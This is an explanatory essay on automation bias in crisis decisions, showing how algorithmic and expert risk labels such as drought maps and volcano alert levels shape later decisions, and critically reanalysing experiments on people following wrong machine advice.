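# Automation bias in crisis decisions and the lasting effect of algorithmic risk labels

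## What automation bias is and what makes crisis decisions different

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking other available evidence. Psychologists first described it among pilots in the 1990s and have since found it in medicine and in routine office tasks. It matters in emergencies because people who manage floods, food shortages, emergency calls and wars increasingly use decision support systems. This software gives a forecast, score or recommendation to a person who keeps the formal power to decide. It typically computes a risk score, which is a number for a person, place or event. Often the user sees only a risk label, such as "low", "moderate" or "high". The value that separates one category from the next is the cut-off.

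Suppose a duty officer at a regional flood centre sees "moderate risk" on her screen at two in the morning for a valley with a few hundred houses. The underlying score is 58 and the cut-off for "high" is 60, but she sees only the label. Under the centre's rules, "high" means waking and evacuating residents, while "moderate" means checking again at six. A farmer has phoned to report water over the lower bridge, and a police patrol has found a culvert blocked with timber, but both reports are in a log two clicks away.

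### One night shift, several ways to go wrong

The officer commits an error of commission if she acts on a wrong automated output, for example by sending the standby crew home because the label wrongly reads "moderate". An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alert, as when she never opens the log. The two errors are slightly harder to separate when a label is always on the screen, since a wrong "moderate" both gives her an output to act on and fails to alert her.

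The term "automation bias" comes from aviation. Airlines and regulators had automated cockpits to reduce human error, and the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied the new errors that the aids made possible. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defined the term as the errors that follow when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In simulated flight tasks described in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, students with a monitoring aid missed more of the events that the aid failed to flag than students who had no aid. The students with the aid still gave more correct responses overall, so an aid can be worth having even if it produces automation bias.

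An officer's choice shows automation bias only if there was evidence against the automated output. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information", and Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, also make contradicting evidence part of the concept. An officer who follows a wrong label when nobody has phoned in has made a mistake, but she has not shown automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which she never opens the log, from a strong form, in which she reads both messages and follows the screen anyway. The evidence must also be "available", which they take to mean that a person with her training could recognise it as contradictory without unreasonable effort. If she is alone on shift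 with four hundred unread messages in the log, the problem is staffing rather than automation bias.

A closely related problem is complacency, in which people detect fewer of a system's malfunctions than they would if they did the job by hand. For example, the officer might be busy with two other valleys and not notice that the river gauge froze at midnight and has shown a flat line since. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey linked complacency to divided attention and argued that it overlaps with automation bias. Later studies have found automation bias in people with only one task, so a heavy workload cannot fully explain it.

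Anchoring is the pull of a first number or category on later estimates, and it can occur without a machine. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) as starting from a value already in view and adjusting too little. In their best-known demonstration, a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65, and people then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median answers were 25% and 45%, respectively. Suppose the officer reads every message in the log. From the messages alone, she would have put the chance of a flood at 80%, but because she has already seen a model's estimate of 40%, she settles on 60%. The model's estimate influenced her even though she did the checking that people skip in the weak form of automation bias.

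*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, treats anchoring on machine advice as a facet of automation bias. That seems fair where people fail to move away from a faulty output, but the distinction between anchoring and neglect still matters for remedies. A rule that makes the officer open the log deals with neglect but may not reduce anchoring. A label can also anchor people in other organisations who never saw the model.

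The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. For example, a "moderate" rating may be correct because the lower bridge floods every winter while the houses stay dry. If the officer disregards the rating because the same system raised a false alarm last month, she evacuates the valley unnecessarily. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, compare this with drivers who forgive their own bad detour but stop trusting a GPS that makes the same mistake. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to tie a bonus to its forecasts, even when they had also watched it beat a human forecaster.

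Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. The earlier experiments conflict with this result less than they appear to because, as Logg and colleagues point out, participants who had not seen the model err chose it more often than they chose a human. An officer could plausibly trust a new system too much until its first false alarm and too little afterwards.

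### Where the machine comes in, and what a crisis changes

Human-factors researchers distinguish four stages at which a machine can take over part of a decision: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the flood centre, gauges and satellites gather the information, and the model analyses it, turning readings into a score and a label. Other software might recommend an action, such as holding and looking again at six, and a fully automatic system would send the evacuation message itself.

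In disaster work, machines mostly gather and analyse information. Full automation is used where people have only seconds to act, as with earthquake warnings, and in some aid schemes that release money or start action when a forecast reaches a value fixed in advance, called a trigger. Designers of these schemes want speed, but they also want to take the decision out of politics. In practice, they hand much of it to whoever picks the data and the threshold.

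Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on Parasuraman and Manzey, report that automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of only supporting analysis. A risk label looks like analysis, but it works as a recommendation once a rulebook pairs "high" with evacuation and "moderate" with waiting. An officer who wants to do something else then needs an override, which is a decision to depart from the category or action the system proposed.

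Crises put particular strain on this arrangement. In ordinary planning, people take longer over decisions with wider effects, but in a crisis they settle in an hour what a planning office would have debated for a year. The decisions also come close together, especially in the first phase. Data are missing, conflicting or skewed towards the places that responders can reach, and there is rarely time to collect more. Many actions are irreversible, which makes it hard to follow the common design advice to give people small steps they can undo. Most laboratory studies involve one operator with one machine, whereas in a crisis police, medical services, aid agencies and volunteers usually all decide at once, partly on one another's information.

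A crisis does not necessarily make people rely more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure raised reliance on automation and others in which it lowered it. It is safer to infer that a crisis makes checking harder at a time when checking may be most useful, because the storm that floods a valley can also knock out the gauges.

### When deferring is right

Following a model's advice is often sensible. Suppose an officer and a model each predict whether there will be a flood. The officer is right 70% of the time, the model is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases, on average, only the model is right in 25.5 (0.85 × 0.30) and only the officer is right in 10.5 (0.70 × 0.15). They therefore disagree in 36 cases, and the model is right in about 71% of those. An officer who knows nothing further about the case should defer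 to the model.

Now suppose a sensor fault that the officer knows about cuts the model's accuracy to 50%. In 15 cases out of 100, the model is right and the officer is wrong, and in 35 the officer is right and the model is wrong. When they disagree, the model is now right only 30% of the time. If she still defers to it, she is making a mistake, and because she knows about the fault, this is a clear case of automation bias.

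In general, if *m* is the model's accuracy and *h* the human's, the chance that the model is right in a disagreement is

*m*(1 − *h*) / [*m*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *m*)]

which is above one half exactly when *m* is greater than *h*. The assumption of independence affects the size of the figure but not its direction. If the officer and the model tend to err together, perhaps because both depend on the same gauge, they disagree less often, and the more accurate of the two is right in an even larger share of the disagreements. What suffers is the comfort of agreement. With independent errors, the shared answer is right 93% of the time when the two agree; with shared errors it is right less often.

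The accuracies have to be the ones that apply tonight. If reports from the farmer and the police patrol make the officer right 90% of the time on nights like this one, the share of disagreements in which the model is right falls to 39%, even if every sensor is working properly. Most real disputes about whether somebody should have overridden a system are about which accuracies applied.

Probabilities also don't measure how bad each outcome would be. If the officer accepts the model's assessment but still sees a 29% chance of a flood, and a missed flood is ten times as bad as a needless evacuation, she should override the "moderate" label and evacuate, even though she doesn't think the label is wrong.

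The calculation shows that one common way of detecting bias cannot by itself separate bias from good policy. Rosbach and colleagues count cases in which an expert first judged correctly and then switched to a wrong machine answer. An officer who sensibly defers to the 85% model every time will also make 10.5 such switches in every hundred cases.

Jovchevski and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that people who defer because they lack confidence in themselves may be acting rationally. They reply that the test is whether trust matches what the system can do, however confident the person feels. In their example, a loan officer tentatively judges an applicant with irregular income "likely creditworthy", then sees a "high-risk" label. He knows that the system's data underrepresent gig workers, but he defers, citing his good experience with the system in general. They call the decision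 biased if it proves incorrect. His knowledge of the data gap seems a better reason to call it biased, because, like the sensor fault, it gave him grounds to doubt the system in this case. Those grounds would remain even if the applicant later defaulted.

### Two measures of reliance

Experiments on advice commonly use a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

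If the officer writes down 80%, then sees the model's 40% and moves to 60%, the weight is (60 − 80) / (40 − 80), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it outright. A negative weight means she moved away from it. The weight is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice. Researchers often clip results to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that clipping can mask the true extent of anchoring.

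Giving an algorithm's advice a high weight is not in itself a sign of bias, and people can prefer algorithms to other people yet still use them too little. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received 163 pounds as advice and guessed again. The weight of advice averaged 0.45 when they believed the figure came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they believed it came from other people. The best weight for advice from one randomly chosen peer is roughly 0.5. The true answer was 164 pounds, so both groups would have done better to move closer to the advice.

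Weight of advice requires the person's estimate from before they saw the system's output, but in a control room the label is usually on the screen first. An agency can more easily use its ordinary records to calculate an acceptance rate, the share of cases in which users keep the output unchanged, but this is the weaker measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish over-reliance, accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, rejecting correct advice, and agreement alone shows neither. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adds that reliance cannot be inferred when the person's first judgment already matched the advice.

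In the example of the officer and the 85% model, she would match the model in 64% of cases even if she never looked at the screen. Her acceptance rate would be 85% if she followed the model every time it was right and never when it was wrong, and 100% if she clicked through without reading. With an accurate model, both good use and blind use produce high acceptance. Telling them apart requires either a record of her judgment before she saw the output or a set of cases in which the output was wrong.

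## Why a risk category can govern the decisions that follow it

By the time the duty officer sees the word "moderate" on her screen, people she may never have met have already settled much of what she will do next. They chose which gauges feed the model, set the cut-off at 60, and wrote the rule that "moderate" means checking again at six o'clock.

### From data to record

These choices are unusually easy to trace in the U.S. Drought Monitor, a weekly drought map. People rather than a model assign its labels, so over-reliance on them isn't strictly automation bias, but organisations use them much as they would a model's.

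The data include rainfall, streamflow, reservoir levels, soil moisture and reports from local experts. Most of the measured indicators are scored as percentiles, which show how unusual the dryness is for that place. The U.S. Drought Monitor's *Drought Classification* defines "severe drought" (D2) as the 5th to the 10th percentile, "extreme drought" (D3) as the 2nd to the 5th, and "exceptional drought" (D4) as the driest 2%. The indicators often fall in different categories, so an author weighs them and decides which label to apply. The authors come from a university centre and two federal agencies, and they take turns every couple of weeks.

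Congress decides how much aid each drought label brings to livestock farmers who lose grazing. If a county reaches D3 (extreme drought) at any time in the grazing season, its farmers qualify for three monthly payments, according to the U.S. Drought Monitor's *Drought Monitor Triggers*. D2 (severe drought) brings less, and it used to have to last eight weeks in a row. USDA's *Supplemental Disaster Assistance Programs, Marketing Assistance Loans, and Sugar Provisions* (2026) explains that a 2025 law cut the wait to four weeks for one payment and added a second payment if D2 holds for seven weeks out of eight. The definition of severe drought did not change, but the label now brings money a month earlier. Farmers in a county that spends eight weeks just on the milder side of the 5th percentile, the line between D2 and D3, can qualify for two payments, while farmers in a neighbouring county that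 crosses the line for one week can qualify for three.

Other organisations base their own measures on the same map. Kelly reports that policymakers use it to restrict water use and that the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, uses it to guide fire bans and evacuations. The map's makers advise against using it to infer specifics about local conditions, but an office checking a farmer's eligibility needs only the published category. The map then becomes part of the record, and the next week's author starts from it. This kind of classification is an institutional anchor, meaning that later decisions, often by several organisations, start from it and seldom depart from it.

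Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, distinguishes predictions from recommendations, which people tend to lump together as "the algorithm". A prediction ranks cases by risk. A recommendation also requires somebody to decide which risks are worth bearing, so the same predictions are consistent with many different recommendations. For example, a hydrologist's estimate of how likely a flood is doesn't determine how many needless evacuations a valley's residents should accept.

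### Three districts

Suppose "moderate" covers flood risks from 0.20 to 0.40 and "high" covers everything above. Preparing a district costs 1 and averts a loss of 4 if the flood comes, so preparing is worthwhile when the risk is above 1/4, or 0.25, which is inside the "moderate" range. *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels* (Papale, 2017) cites work by Marzocchi and Woo that applies the same reasoning to volcanoes: an evacuation is justified once the probability of an eruption exceeds the cost of evacuating divided by the loss from staying.

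| District | Risk | Label | Expected loss averted | Net gain from preparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | moderate | 0.84 | −0.16 |
| B | 0.39 | moderate | 1.56 | +0.56 |
| C | 0.41 | high | 1.64 | +0.64 |

A and B are both labelled "moderate", but B needs sandbags and A does not. C also needs sandbags and is labelled "high", although the difference between its estimated risk and B's is probably smaller than the model's error. If "high" means prepare and "moderate" means wait, B will not get the sandbags it needs.

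The loss from using a coarse label instead of exact scores depends mainly on which action goes with the label. If a large number of "moderate" districts have risks spread evenly across the band, an official who could see every score would prepare only those above 0.25, for an average gain of 0.225 per district. A rule to prepare them all gains 0.20 per district, and a rule to wait gains nothing. Using the label therefore loses 0.025 per district if the rule is to prepare, and nine times as much if the rule is to wait.

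Moving the cut-off to 0.25 would remove the loss, but only for this decision. A hospital that spends 1 on moving patients to avert a loss of 10 should act when the probability reaches 0.10, and a factory that would lose 1 by shutting down to avert a loss of 2 should wait until it reaches 0.50. Even a single decision may not have a fixed threshold. Papale describes a retrospective calculation for the 1631 eruption of Vesuvius. Allowing for how the probability changes during an evacuation lowered the threshold by 13%, which would have brought the call to evacuate forward by six days.

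### Five ways a label can take hold

If the official in charge of district B waits, she may not know that the risk is 0.39. This explanation, lost information, assumes that she sees only the label and would have used the score if she had it. *Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018) draws on 93 interviews with staff and users of five US volcano observatories. One scientist said "You can't just project a ten-dimensional problem down to one dimension" and keep its complexity. If lost information is the cause, decisions should be similar within a category and jump at the cut-off, and the jump should mostly disappear once officials can see the scores. But a jump is not enough to show bias, because a perfectly rational official who saw only the label would produce the same one. If most "moderate" districts have a risk near 0.22, she is right to wait, even though B's risk is higher.

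Anchoring would affect what an official believes. She has the river readings and perhaps even the score, but she starts from "moderate" and adjusts too little. Two officials with identical evidence would give different probabilities of a flood if one saw "moderate" and the other saw "high". The difference should appear even when nobody's job or budget depends on following the label, and it should shrink if the officials write down their own estimates before seeing the label. Experimenters can test this by assigning labels at random, but agencies' ordinary records seldom include the official's own estimate.

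A rule that ties measures to labels can produce the same behaviour without affecting belief. The official still puts the risk at 0.39 but waits because the protocol requires it. If the rule is the cause, her behaviour will change when somebody rewrites the rule and leaves the label alone, as Congress did with severe drought. Comparing countries could also help. Japan's volcano alert levels specify danger areas and the extent of evacuation, whereas the levels in the United States and New Zealand describe the volcano and leave the response to others. If rules matter most, evacuations should follow changes of level more closely in Japan.

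Rules also give people a reason to influence the label. An assessor who knows what losses or benefits a "high" label will bring may nudge a borderline case. The result is bunching, an unusual number of cases just to one side of a cut-off, which researchers have found in hunger data. The pressure can also be open. Kelly lists advocacy from local politicians among the inputs to the Drought Monitor. Papale argues that volcanologists who raise an alert level in effect trigger public measures, whether or not the scale mentions any.

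A label can also influence decisions through blame. An official who errs by following the label can point to it, but if she departs from it and errs, she takes the blame herself. In Albright's model of this, a judge sets bail, and mistakes harm her only by damaging her reputation. If an official recommendation only informs the judge, adding one to a risk level she already knows should not change her decisions. If it also reduces the damage from mistakes that agree with it, she should follow it more often even though her beliefs have not changed. Albright's Kentucky data fit the second explanation, since judges there required money bail less often after recommendations were added to risk levels they already knew.

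The effect can be large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose the official in B feels that a missed flood is four times as bad as preparing, so she acts when her estimate of the risk is above 0.25. If the "moderate" label halves the blame for a missed flood, her threshold rises to 0.5, and she waits at 0.39. If the label were "high" and ignoring it doubled the blame, her threshold would fall to 0.125, though her estimate would still be 0.39. This mechanism should also make overrides lopsided, with officials especially reluctant to downgrade a "high", because a disaster after a downgrade is the error that is easiest to pin on one person.

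Some testimony suggests that people follow risk tools to protect themselves professionally. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable but preferred to use them because they lowered their professional risk. They also describe American doctors who hesitate to prescribe against a monitoring system's recommendation because the system may flag them as overprescribers, which can lead to the loss of their licence. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not match the defendant's risk assessment. These anecdotes and stated preferences make the mechanism plausible but don't show how much of anyone's behaviour it explains.

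The fifth mechanism is persistence, which can start with sensible habits. Drought Monitor authors build on the previous week's map, and *Beyond the Map* (Baranick, 2026) notes that they generally move an area by only one category a week. Drought usually changes slowly, so most of this steadiness is justified, but the map can lag when conditions change quickly. Baranick gives the example of a farmer in eastern Nebraska whose crop is withering in extreme heat while the map still shows no drought in her area. To show undue persistence, a researcher would have to find labels that move less than the underlying data warrant, not just labels that seldom move.

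Some labels change very little. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the United States used until 2011 changed 17 times in eight years but never dropped to either of the two lowest levels, according to the Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level*. Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* lists a "sunset provision" in the replacement system, under which an alert lapses unless officials extend it. Definitions can also become outdated. "Exceptional" drought should occur about 2% of the time, but *Emerging Climate Trends Make Monitoring Drought More Complex* (2024) reports that some places in the western United States spent up to 18% of the years 2000 to 2022 in it. The land may well have been that dry, but a measure designed for a rare emergency can become routine there without anyone deciding that it should.

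A label's persistence is a bigger problem when people pass the label on without the doubts and local knowledge behind it. Fearnley and Beaven describe an Alaskan pilot who learned, while flying to Hawaii, that the volcano Kilauea was at orange. In Alaska that had meant a possible ash eruption, so he expected a diversion. He landed without incident and later learned that Kilauea was already erupting, but with an ash plume so small that it restricted only low flights close to the volcano. The pilot was too cautious, but an organisation that learned the meaning of orange in Hawaii could underestimate the danger in Alaska. When several agencies copy one label, they will probably make the same errors too, so their agreement gives an outsider little evidence that the label is right.

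A label can also determine how much new evidence anyone collects. One observatory scientist told Fearnley and Beaven that how fast staff process and release information depends on the alert level. Suppose each inspection has an even chance of exposing a wrong rating. If inspectors visit districts rated "high" daily and districts rated "low" monthly, a wrong "high" rating will take two days to correct on average, and a wrong "low" rating will take two months. Mistaken "low" ratings would then last longest, and the file would show no problems because nobody had checked.

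A high acceptance rate, such as the one in Spanish police records on domestic violence, is compatible with all five mechanisms and with a system that is usually right.

### Is it bias or obedience?

Suppose the protocol for district B forbids deploying crews when the label is "moderate" and allows no exceptions. The official privately puts the risk at 0.39 and keeps the crews at home. She thinks the label is misleading but is obeying an order, so this is not the strong form of automation bias, even though she has followed a label against better evidence. The fault lies in the rule, which makes crews wait throughout a band that runs up to 0.40. Training her to question the model would not get them deployed.

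Jovchevski and colleagues similarly distinguish automation bias from deference caused by institutional pressure, like that of the Canadian judges, though they find such deference troubling. The distinction seems right, and it matters for remedies, because a warning on the screen might help someone who over-trusts a label but does not help someone who fears a disciplinary hearing.

The distinction between bias and constraint is less clear when an official may override the label but must first complete, say, an hour of forms and an interview with a supervisor. It then helps to ask what she believed and what burden or blame she would have faced for acting on it. She was biased if she never opened the log, or if her estimate moved towards the label for no good reason. If she still believed 0.39 and waited, she did so because of the rule or the blame she would have faced.

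An official who has to follow a rating can still show automation bias. Even if she isn't allowed to deploy crews, she can usually pass on the farmer's report about the bridge, and she shows automation bias if she keeps it to herself because the rating seemed to settle the matter. The people who write the rules can be biased too. If ministry officials tie evacuations to a label because they overestimate the model, the rule carries their over-reliance into the decisions of every officer who follows it. Required deference can also lead to automation bias, because, as Jovchevski and colleagues warn, incentives to defer can gradually make people less critical.

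### What labels are good for

Emergency agencies still have reason to use categories. In December 1989 a Boeing 747 lost power in all four engines during an eruption of Redoubt in Alaska, glided down 4 kilometres and restarted its engines about 1 kilometre above the nearby peaks. The scientist in charge at the Alaska Volcano Observatory then proposed a four-colour code for airlines. According to Fearnley and Beaven, colleagues from several specialities expanded it into a six-by-six grid at a staff meeting, but the observatory returned to four colours afterwards. The grid would have held more information, but pilots need a code they can understand at a glance. The colour code has since become an international standard.

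Labels are quick to read but can be slow to issue. An emergency user in the Cascades complained to Fearnley and Beaven that officials had debated the wording of a statement during the volcanic unrest of 2004. The user said, "we just need to know that something has changed".

Categories also let organisations with different jobs talk about the same thing. Fearnley and Beaven borrow Star and Griesemer's sociological term "boundary object" for something that several groups can use in their own ways while still recognising it as the same thing. But scientists in the interviews meant the alert level as a summary of the volcano's activity, while emergency managers took it as a measure of urgency. Orange could mean either that an eruption might be imminent or that a harmless one was in progress. Observatories therefore telephoned the main agencies whenever a level changed, so that people could ask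 why.

Equal treatment is perhaps the strongest argument for attaching a fixed rule to a label. Two farmers in counties with the same drought record qualify for the same number of payments, even if one of them knows the governor. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to numbers and fixed procedures largely when outsiders distrust them, because a rule protects them from the charge of favouritism. Officials who depart from the rule lose that protection, so the same rule that ensures equal treatment also exposes them to blame if they make an exception.

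A rule that officials set in advance can also withstand political pressure on the day, though whoever assigns the label then faces some of that pressure. Papale proposes that scientists issue only probabilities and leave the thresholds to people with a mandate to decide. This would work well in the three-district example, since the hospital, the factory and the flood crew could each apply their own threshold. Fearnley and Beaven reply that scientists who communicate with decision-makers cannot confine themselves to science, and that the users they interviewed relied on conversation to make sense of a warning. An officer alone at two in the morning may have no threshold worked out and no one to call.

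Labels probably suit aviation so well because most pilots face roughly the same choice between using extra fuel on a detour and risking ash that can stop the engines. People who live near a volcano face many different choices, which may be partly why volcanologists have never agreed on a worldwide alert scale for people on the ground.

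## Experiments on following wrong machine advice

Participants judge a case alone, receive a machine's advice that is sometimes wrong, and then judge the case again. The researchers therefore know what each participant thought before seeing the advice. If a participant was right at first and switches to the wrong answer after wrong advice, the advice is the likely cause.

This design misses errors of omission almost entirely. The adviser gives an answer in every round, so participants never face a system that fails to raise an alarm when it should. Skitka's flight simulations could detect such errors because the students had instruments to watch as well as the monitoring aid. The design also requires participants to commit to an answer before the advice arrives, which is required in few control rooms, and it usually puts the contrary evidence in front of them instead of in a log they would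 have to open. For these reasons it may understate how often people defer at work, although participants with nothing at stake may also take less care than an officer would.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments on a military task. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. Participants compared the wings and tail with a guide. They practised on five clear images with no time limit, learning each time whether they were right, and then completed ten timed rounds. In the five easier rounds, they had 10 seconds and some features were partly hidden. In the five harder rounds, they had 7 seconds and a feature was completely hidden.

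After most answers, participants received a recommendation from a "team member" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they called this adviser a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was correct. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

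Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for an AI than for a human. With an AI adviser, the estimated chance of switching was 19% for the participants least familiar with AI, 29% for those in the middle of the scale and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and better judgment among those who know more.

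The difficulty with this reading is that a switch from wrong to right counts the same as a switch from right to wrong. A supplementary analysis separates the two for people who had done badly during practice. The share of their switches that went from wrong to right rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This supports the claim about knowledge better than the curve does, because it shows people switching at the right times.

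The task was also so hard that participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing would have given them 2.5. Somebody who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to defer to an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive tests. People who got every practice image wrong switched in over 25% of rounds with an AI adviser, compared with 18% for those who got every image right, a pattern that sensible advice-taking would also produce.

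### West Point cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups did the same task. This time the researchers separated right advice from wrong, and they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against the image. The civilians followed wrong advice in 9.0% of rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of rounds.

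When the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, the rates of following wrong advice came out at 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets. It would be strange for differences in age or knowledge to double both rates. The reason is that the lower percentages are shares of all rounds with an AI adviser, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could follow wrong advice. The adjusted rates come only from rounds with wrong advice. Since the researchers chose right or wrong advice at random, about half the rounds should have had wrong advice, and halving the denominator almost reproduces the adjusted figures:

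| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with an AI adviser | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of wrong-advice rounds, if half were wrong | 18.0% | 7.8% |
| Adjusted estimate for wrong-advice rounds | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The higher figures are the better estimate of the chance that a person follows wrong advice when she gets it. They probably still understate susceptibility, because wrong advice can only mislead someone who started with the right answer. Cadets had scored 77% in practice and the matched civilians 52%, so the cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is more impressive given that they probably started with more right answers.

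The 45% figure for "algorithm aversion" is much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues say their analysis covers AI advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the counts don't fit that description. Each participant had a four-in-nine chance of an AI adviser in each round, so 702 civilians playing five easier rounds should have produced about 1,560 AI rounds, close to the 1,592 in the analysis. For the cadets, the expected number is 524 and the analysis has 516. If the researchers had kept only the disagreements, both totals should have been far smaller.

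The paper therefore seems to have counted a cadet as averse to algorithms even if she answered "enemy", received the correct advice "enemy" from the AI and kept her answer. Correct advice should have come up in about 258 of the cadets' rounds. If their first answers were right as often as during practice, the advice matched those answers in about 200 of these rounds, which would leave roughly 30 real refusals among the 229 that the paper counts. This estimate is rough, since accuracy under a time limit may have differed from accuracy during practice. But it casts doubt on the paper's conclusions that aversion was far more common than automation bias and that cadets were as averse as civilians.

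Even a real refusal may not mean distrust of the machine, because Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's own first answer. Raees and Papangelis use a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. This suggests a better test, which would take only the rounds in which the AI disagreed with the participant and compare how often participants switched to the AI's answer when it was right and when it was wrong.

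It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped. But once the analysis accounted for whether participants were cadets or civilians, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets were all at one American academy, whereas the civilians came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier. Cadets were also more sceptical of AI. More of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than people, while more civilians agreed than disagreed. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whereas the matched civilians switched about as often for either. But whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference in either group, so the experiment may have measured how people treat advice in general.

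### The same advice from a human expert

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for automation bias by checking whether people followed an algorithm more than a human expert when both gave the same advice against the same contrary evidence.

Their Dutch participants imagined sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Some read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe.

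Most participants followed the written evaluation. Among 605 citizens, 11.5% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from an algorithm and 11.9% when it came from consultants. In a second sample of 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among 1,345 civil servants, 4.8% followed the algorithm and 8.6% followed the consultants. This difference was significant, but in the opposite direction to automation bias.

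The civil servants answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and officials had wrongly accused large numbers of families of fraud. Among the 498 civil servants who said they had not previously known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap shrank to 6.9% against 8.8% and was no longer significant. Publicity about the scandal therefore probably caused much of the extra caution.

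These experiments are evidence against a large general preference for algorithms over experts. With both citizen samples combined, they could have detected a difference of about five percentage points. They can't show that nobody relied too much on the score, because a person who trusts algorithms and consultants equally blindly wouldn't affect the comparison. This limitation is important for a flood officer, since if she follows a wrong "moderate" against the farmer's report, the houses flood whether a model or a hydrologist chose the label.

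It is also unclear whether following the score was a mistake. The exercise had no right answer, and a participant who believed the 95% figure had a good reason to trust the score over one officer's remarks. Some of the large majority who overrode it may have been showing algorithm aversion. The set-up made careful judgment much easier than it is on a night shift. The contrary evidence was in the same table as the score, and the researchers describe no time limit. In the citizen samples, they dropped anyone who failed an attention check or finished in under three minutes, which probably removed some of the people least likely to weigh the evidence.

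Reliance can also be higher in particular cases than on average. In the second citizen sample, participants of Dutch descent followed a low score 12.3% of the time when the teacher had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. The statistical evidence for this difference is borderline, and the civil servants showed the reverse pattern, 5.0% against 8.3%. If the citizens' result is real, people accept a score more readily when it fits what they already believe about the person.

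### Systems that are nearly always right

Reading that a score is 95% accurate is different from working for years with a system that hardly ever fails. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, cites earlier reviews which found that higher accuracy tends to increase trust in a system and make people less likely to examine its output. Kahn and colleagues note that one of those reviews, by Lyell and Coiera, found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system's accuracy was constantly high than when it varied.

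This is unsurprising, because the rarer errors are, the more checking it takes to find one. Suppose an officer takes one minute to check an output. If one output in ten is wrong, she finds an error every ten minutes on average. If one in a thousand is wrong, she finds one for nearly 17 hours of checking, and she has probably learned to skip the checks long before then.

People can over-rely on a system more and still make fewer mistakes. If a system errs in 10 cases out of 100 and its users catch half of the errors, five wrong decisions remain. If a system errs in only one case out of 100, one wrong decision remains even if its users never catch an error. The second system is better as long as it stays accurate, but it may become less accurate in an emergency, and by then its users have lost the habit of checking its advice.

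The aircraft experiments could not reproduce that habit, because they lasted ten rounds and about half the advice was wrong. The 8% and 18% rates are therefore weak evidence of what an operator would do when a trusted system fails for the first time in months. She might well follow it more often.

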